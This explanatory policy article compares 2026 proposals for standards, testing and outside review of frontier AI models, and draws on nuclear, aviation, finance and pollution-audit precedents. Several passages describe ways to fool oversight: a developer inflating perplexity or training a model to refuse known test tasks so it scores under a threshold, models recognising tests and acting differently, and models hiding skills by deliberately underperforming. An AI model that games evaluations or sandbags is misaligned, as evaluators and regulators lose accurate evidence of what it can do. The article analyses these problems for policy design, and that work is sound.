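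According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic has since disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations. A single model above that threshold could still bring the company under the law, but duties that apply only to such models might not cover some of the most capable products on the market.

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance resembles the documents the Nuclear Energy Institute writes for nuclear plants, except that no AI regulator in the United States reviews it and decides whether to endorse it. The federal government mostly relies on voluntary arrangements. For example, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five developers to test models before release, according to CSIS.

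The EU's code is closer to the nuclear arrangement. The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and developers, academics and civil society groups commented on successive drafts. The final version came out in July 2025, and the Commission approved it as an adequate way for developers to show they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. A developer may use another method, much as a US plant owner may depart from a regulatory guide. The Commission can enforce those duties from August 2026.

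The code also covers more kinds of harm than the state laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. But developers who sign its safety chapter define their own risk levels and justify them to the Commission. The outside chairs decided what a framework must contain and let the companies set most of the numbers.

### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

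Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it has not seen before. If a text has N tokens, and the model gave a probability of p₁ to the first correct token, p₂ to the second and so on, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

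perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss".

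OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, estimates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but about five months at the new one, which is a short time to agree on a standard.

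Perplexity is easier to specify than a cyberattack test, but that is because it doesn't measure any particular harm. Drafters don't have to choose tools, count attempts or train graders. They also don't have to replace the measure each time models master a set of tasks.

### Does perplexity miss what matters?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main drawback is that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

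Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of what a finished model can do. Faisal and the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, both report the numbers:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

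A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same log-perplexity, but their capability scores were 130, 133 and 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar log-perplexity despite coming out almost three years apart, so a limit during those years would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress.

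This is strong evidence against using perplexity alone, but OpenAI had not quite proposed that. Pachocki listed the same weakness, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that perplexity should be "used alongside other evaluations". Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) sensibly argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that missing some kinds of progress makes a perplexity limit incomplete but not harmful, and that developers could add other limits later.

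Kaplan would reply that an incomplete limit can change what developers do. Developers barred from improving pretraining have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's own automated tests give this some support. IT之家 reports that misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. However, Kaplan warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates the comparison.

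Researchers could also keep discovering better training methods while a limit was in force, and a company that later broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could use them to catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, though they note that almost every plan for slowing AI development has it.

### Can a developer game it?

Developers cannot yet compare their perplexity scores directly, because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 400-character passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 100 for each. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.00. If the other uses 80 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.25. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead gives 0.25 for both. A standard could require this calculation and a common set of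 texts. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put the texts together fairly easily.

Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token that contains a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite if the test contains one. Since a limit would forbid perplexity *below* a certain level, the model would pass.

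Anyone would notice that trick, but a less extreme one would work. Suppose a developer trains a model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 to give a probability of one in a million to a token that makes up 1% of the test text. That token alone adds about 0.14 to the average, since −ln(0.000001) is 13.8. If the model still averages 0.70 on the rest of the text, its log-perplexity rises to 0.83. On OpenAI's scale, that would move it from the range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to well above the level at which the mathematical results began.

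An auditor who could examine the training data and the model would probably find this. The auditor would have more trouble judging a company that had changed its tokens or training method for an ordinary technical reason and happened to get a worse score. Someone would have to interpret the rule, and as the Hydrolevel case showed, who interprets a standard can matter as much as who wrote it.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures. Faisal lists a capability score for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside each company would verify the results. These measures cover more of what matters, but the drafter would again have to make most of the choices about tasks, effort and thresholds.

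The two companies are competitors, and the measure they settle on could decide which of them has to slow down first. A perplexity limit would affect a company that relies on large pretrained models sooner than one that gets more out of reinforcement learning. The published figures don't show which company would be affected sooner, or that either proposal was self-serving. The exchange also brought out data that no outside committee could have produced.

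### How well do tests predict behaviour in use?

Evaluators are cautious about their results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is "very difficult" to learn much about a model outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several systems working together, because each step adds new reasons for the outcome to vary.

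A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when inspecting a pressure vessel. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models think nobody is watching. This problem is worse for tests of behaviour than for perplexity, which developers measure before most of the training that shapes how a model acts. A model could also hide a dangerous skill by deliberately doing badly on a test.

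Testing is still useful. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal, which he called "really good news". Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, said test results are still among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. High scores are also easier to interpret than low ones. A model that breaks into a realistic network during a test has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may only have been given the wrong tools.

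A standard can set the conditions of testing, though this won't fix a weak link between test results and real use. It can specify how many attempts a model gets, how much computing power the testers may use, whether safeguards stay on, and which settings and failed runs the report must list. It can also require the developer to set the threshold before testing. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, similarly specifies how thoroughly developers must test a program.

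Several evaluation organisations have already adopted a standard of this kind, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside testing and includes questions about conflicts of interest. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before its release in five business days. It narrowed the evaluation to fit, but then got only four days. AEF-1 did not get SecureBio more time, but SecureBio's disclosure under the standard let outsiders see how little time it had.

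## Proposals for a joint standards body for AI developers

No rule required OpenAI to give SecureBio more time. In 2026, AI companies, members of Congress and the White House all proposed ways to make outside checks more consistent. All the plans call for someone other than the developer to examine the most capable models. They differ on who should write the tests, and some give no one the power to reject a bad test.

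### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI. The federal government would oversee it, but the industry would probably provide most of the money. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

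The body would work roughly like this:

1. It chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class".
2. The developer of such a model voluntarily shares it with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
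4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical vulnerabilities.

Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the US market. Hassabis does not explain who would decide whether the tests were effective, or what would count as a pass.

By the AEF-1 standard, 30 days is about enough time for a serious evaluation. But "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could comply by sharing its model for only a week.

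At first, the body would develop its tests in consultation with the developers. Hassabis thinks it should eventually write its own "held-out" tests, which developers would not see in advance. He wants to prevent overfitting, in which a model does well on familiar questions without having the general skill. On tests of dangerous abilities, a developer may instead be tempted to aim for a low score, which makes release easier.

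Suppose a test consists of 100 hacking tasks, and a model that completes 20 or more needs extra safeguards. A new model can complete 30. Its developer has seen 60 of the tasks and trains the model to refuse them. If all the tasks are equally hard, the model will still complete about 12 of the other 40, which is too few to require the safeguards. The model's ability to hack has not changed, and an attacker might still be able to use it by wording a request differently.

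Outsiders can't check secret tests for mistakes. ASME, by contrast, publishes its drafts for public comment, and Graham Wallis found the errors in the sump guidance by working through published equations. The body could partly solve this problem by publishing its methods and a few sample tasks, and letting outside experts examine the full set in private.

### How FINRA works

Hassabis's model for the body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US securities brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that it makes and enforces rules for its own industry, and its funding comes mainly from fees on brokerage firms. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join, so a firm can't avoid a penalty by resigning. FINRA inspects firms and can fine brokers or bar them from the industry.

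FINRA writes rules and checks compliance under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. FINRA generally has to submit a new rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and decides whether to approve it. Some minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend those within 60 days. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself and overturn its penalties.

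FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an article for the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations. This requirement is a stronger safeguard than ANSI's balance rule, which allows several industry categories to form a majority together. However, the article reports concerns about "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board's priorities move away from the public's.

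Nguyen and colleagues think a similar body for AI could be reasonable, and could even report to the SEC. But testing a model is harder than examining a broker. An examiner can often learn from a firm's records whether it held enough capital or overcharged a customer. AI evaluation has no settled methods, so the supervising agency would need people who could tell a good test from a bad one, and the SEC would have to hire most of them.

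The results would also be more sensitive than FINRA's. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas an AI body would soon have a good deal of it. With early access to every leading company's models, the body would become a prime target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues want it to decide before its first test which kinds of results it will publish, which it will share only with the developer and which it will classify.

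### A Standards Authority without the government

Within days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop for a body like FINRA. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration.

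On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of 5 December 2026, there was no reliable report that it had launched.

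According to a Chinese summary of the story, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), the Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out the safety commitments they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, how it would divide that work with the government's testing centre, or which companies could join.

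The White House apparently encouraged this. 李 reports that after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia openly opposed the government's plan, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

Having AI developers write the standards first has some merit, because they can begin at once and a later regulator would have a draft to work from. The Nuclear Energy Institute drafted its guidance on emergency equipment very quickly after Fukushima, but a government order came first, and the NRC reviewed the result.

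The Authority would copy FINRA's industry side, but it would set standards without needing approval from an outside regulator like the SEC. No law would require a developer to join or stay, so a founder could resign if the Authority set a test it was about to fail. The Authority might still have some influence because customers and insurers could insist on its certificates, but it would have the most influence over companies that already wanted to cooperate.

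The lack of a government supervisor could also cause legal problems. Hassabis suggested that the body he proposed might coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the risks became serious enough. An agreement among competitors to slow down could look like an illegal restraint of trade, even if they had good reasons for it. In 1975, the Supreme Court held that brokers' fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising them. A purely private authority could not make that argument, and ASME's defeat in the *Hydrolevel* case shows that a standards body can be liable for what its volunteers do.

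### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed a one-page accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. They agreed that each company would have four layers of control:

- internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
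- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. By early November, his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

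The accord has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. As the National Law Review notes, it also doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, what the auditor should test or whether anyone will publish the results. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could therefore report that a company's monitoring had broken down, but might not report that it was too weak if it worked as designed.

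Still, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, which gives it one advantage over the planned Authority. The accord also does not rule out making the four steps law.

### Anthropic's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but had already called for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares advanced AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposes regulating them much as the FAA regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test each model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block the model's release.

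The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei is stricter about this than the FAA, which let Boeing's own employees assess much of the 737 MAX.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each developer would write its own safety framework, test its models for the four risks and publish a risk report at least every six months. It would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports and have access to the most capable models.

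The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, including any disagreement about how dangerous the models were. This would be more useful than checking whether the developer had followed its own procedures. Anthropic lists several options for keeping the evaluator independent.

The framework is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Under the main approach that Anthropic describes, a developer could release a model without advance approval, and an agency could step in afterwards if it found one of these violations:

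- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's or evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, block new releases until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. An evaluation as rushed as SecureBio's might well count as a violation, so these powers would be an improvement.

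However, one of Anthropic's optional safeguards would weaken the agency by letting it act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The restriction is meant to prevent officials from abusing their power, and it would protect a company from a hostile administration, which is a reasonable concern. But it would also prevent the agency from rejecting an industry argument on its merits, as the NRC did with ASME's Note 9 on reactor vessel heads. If a developer and its evaluator made the same mistake, the agency could not act even if one of its engineers noticed.

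Anthropic wants a government agency to become able to do the evaluations itself, which would partly solve this problem. Its framework is less specific about who would write a common set of tests. Developers would choose their own tests, and the government would publish standards for evaluators.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for a federal law is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and place duties on developers according to their size. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes three tiers, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it:

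| Tier | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
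| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and developers would then write them. The yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, would mainly check compliance. An IVO would have the harder task of judging whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

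IVOs would also write some of the standards. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require an organisation that wants a licence to submit a plan with the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. Under the bill, the Under Secretary could license the organisation only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified were found to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

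Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. That is probably right, but competition could also lead to different tests for similar models. The Under Secretary's staff would have to be able to recognise a weak plan, because they alone would decide whether to approve it.

The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion a year in benefits, but has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so on a simple reading the model passes. An aircraft designer can't argue this way, because the limit on catastrophic failures is the same however useful the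 aircraft is.

The size thresholds have gaps too. A company with $4 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over three years would not need an IVO, because its revenue is too low. This could easily happen, since AI companies often spend heavily long before they earn much. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but could not lower them, which is odd when developers are learning to train more capable models with less computing. In its own framework, Anthropic sets the computing threshold at a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's and suggests adding a threshold based on what models can do.

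The Secretary of Commerce could restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in court. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

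The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year after the first suitable IVO was licensed to hire one. Even if the first licence came on the same day as the rules, the deadline for hiring an IVO could fall about 18 months after the bill became law.

The bill is still far from that point. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan released a revised version that month without waiting for him. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves. It would also override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, whereas the July version would have blocked new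 state requirements on the same subjects. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### The government's own reviewer

The federal government has a small office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. It is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and until recently was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If the government had to judge an industry standard today, CAISSI would be the obvious office to do it.

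CAISI would struggle to do the work on its budget of $10 million a year, the same as in the previous two years. A House bill would double that, but its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months, as SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports. Arvind Raman, who directs the Commerce Department's standards institute, has also run the office since then.

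The public can't see much of what the office finds. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models in June. The office had not resumed publishing them in November, when the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference with its findings. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence.

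Transformer describes the office's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and the office was still testing models in July. But no law requires developers or other agencies to listen to it. Its tests seem to have had little effect on the administration's decision in the summer to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it has six to eight times as much funding as the American office, depending on the estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic have credited it with finding several vulnerabilities in their recent models, and in the same documents they credit the American office with none. Funding is probably only part of the reason, because the British institute also has closer ties to the rest of its government.

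The NRC can reject an industry document, explain why in public and enforce its decision. CAISI currently can't do any of these things. New powers would help only if Congress also funded enough staff and protected their right to publish.

### Who should pay for the specifications?

Nguyen and colleagues object most strongly to letting AI companies pay for the standards that will govern them. They compare this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Under their plan, only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would instead fund shared testing tools through an engineering group such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation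 with security expertise, with a civil liberties group.

In his original essay, Hassabis argued that industry should fund the body because it will need world-class experts and enough computing power for large-scale tests. This is a good argument about testing, but it applies less well to writing specifications, which mostly requires people. A government or a group of foundations could afford to fund that work. Fifty specialists at an illustrative $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, half of what Obernolte thinks the government's testing office needs.

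Finding fifty specialists with no ties to the industry is the harder problem. Paul Christiano is reportedly among the people being considered as scientific advisers to the Standards Authority, though the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. According to 李, he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and also advises the government's testing office. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the shortage and propose scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators, but these would take years to produce results.

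The proposed funding rule, which would keep industry money away from the drafters, is stricter than anything in nuclear power or aviation, where companies routinely pay the engineers who sit on drafting committees. Such a rule would have made the ASME Code impossible in its present form. But the NRC can overrule ASME, and the case for keeping industry money away from drafters is stronger when no regulator can overrule them.

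Evaluators with neutral funding could still be denied access to the models. Developers let evaluators in at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year contracts covering both access and funding, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The contracts would cover models that the company uses internally as well as those it releases.

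### Would a standards body keep out competitors?

The other main criticism comes from companies outside the group. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, and says the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the ...". 李 reports a similar fear that the Standards Authority could become a barrier to open-source developers in particular.

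Gomez has a commercial interest in saying this, but George Stigler would have expected the same thing. A standard could favour its authors without naming any competitor. Suppose it required every developer to be able to withdraw a model or repair it after release. Google can do this with a model that runs on its own computers, but a developer whose model is on thousands of other people's machines can't, even if the model is no more dangerous. But being unable to withdraw a dangerous model is a safety problem, so a fair committee might write the same rule.

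Hassabis's plan includes several answers to this criticism. Open-source representatives would sit on the board. Models below the frontier, including most from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Any company could qualify as a "Frontier Lab" by building a good enough model, and the same tests would apply to open and closed models from every country.

The exemption should protect small companies, at least for now. It does not protect a company that has almost caught up with the leaders, which is the competitor they have most reason to fear. That company would face its first review just as it became a threat, under tests that its established rivals had helped to write. The body would also choose the benchmarks used to decide which companies count as frontier developers, so a few seats for open-source representatives on a large board might offer little reassurance.

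Amodei's plan instead addresses the problem by limiting the government's power to the four risks and calling for protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act place their heaviest duties on companies with large budgets, which spares most new entrants. These measures would lower small companies' compliance costs but give them little say in writing the rules.

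Nguyen and colleagues come closer to answering Gomez's question about who gets to participate. They would reserve seats for public interest groups and for allied governments, which may otherwise be reluctant to accept an American industry body as a judge of international standards.

### Who would do what

| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who approves it | Who checks the models or companies | Position in early December 2026 |
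|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first in consultation with developers | Not specified, beyond federal oversight | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Proposal only |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The Authority, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning | Nobody outside it | Outside testers and certified auditors, and possibly the Authority itself | No confirmed launch |
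| Amodei's and Anthropic's plan | Each developer writes its framework, and government sets standards for evaluators | No advance approval of frameworks, but an agency could penalise violations | Independent evaluators or a government agency | Proposal only |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Developers write frameworks, government sets minimum requirements and IVOs propose their own methods | The Under Secretary approves each IVO's methods | Auditors check compliance and IVOs judge adequacy | In the House, with a revised version from Trahan |
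| White House accord | Each company, with joint standards to follow | Each company | Internal teams and an outside auditor, who report to a board committee | Signed, but voluntary |

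## What makes an outside reviewer independent

Most of the proposals for AI rely on an outside auditor, evaluator or IVO, and they usually describe that reviewer as independent. But a company can influence a reviewer in several ways, so independence is easier to judge by asking five separate questions:

1. Who selects the reviewer?
2. Who pays?
3. What may the reviewer see?
4. Who controls publication?
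5. What follows from a bad finding?

Suppose a government agency picks an evaluator at random to test a new AI model's hacking skills. A public fund pays the evaluator, who may publish anything, and the agency will block the model's release if the evaluator finds a serious danger. But the developer provides only the version that ordinary customers will use, which refuses most requests to hack. The evaluator honestly reports that the model did not break into any system, although it might do so for a thief who stole it and removed its safeguards. The evaluator meets the requirements for selection, funding, publication and consequences but lacks the necessary access, so its report is nearly worthless as evidence of what the model can do.

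Real reviewers have failed on other questions. The reactor safeguards committee has no veto, and Boeing paid the delegates who judged its aircraft.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest experiment on how auditors are chosen and paid took place among factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996, the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. A private auditor visits the plant in three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the court required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and provided that auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

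But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed the rules there for two years:

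- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
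- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the ordinary system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' figures with independent measurements in both groups:

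| Measure | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to backchecks | 56% | About 62% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

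"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. An auditor who invents a number has a reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously good. The reform cut the gap between reported and actual compliance by 81%, from 29 percentage points to about five. Auditors still reported far too many particle readings just below the limit, so some false reporting continued.

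In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the reformed system. The difference therefore did not come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also lower at the reformed plants, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit,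 but in under 10% of cases when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. A few ordinary plants with very high readings account for part of the fall, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme values.

### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, central pay and backchecks together because the sample was too small to test each one alone. The study therefore does not show that paying auditors from a common pool would work by itself. The researchers doubted it would, since a plant that could choose its auditor could still look for a lenient one. They also thought that if nobody checked auditors' work, the auditors would probably pocket higher fees or pass some of the money back to the plants.

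The evidence on two of the parts is suggestive, but it doesn't come from random comparisons. The pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began. Audit firms that had recently had a backcheck also became more accurate at ordinary plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too.

The experiment did not change the answers to three of the five questions. Before it began, auditors could take measurements inside the plants, their reports went to the regulator, and the regulator imposed serious penalties. Even so, about 30% of the reformed plants failed to submit an audit each year, roughly the same share as before the experiment.

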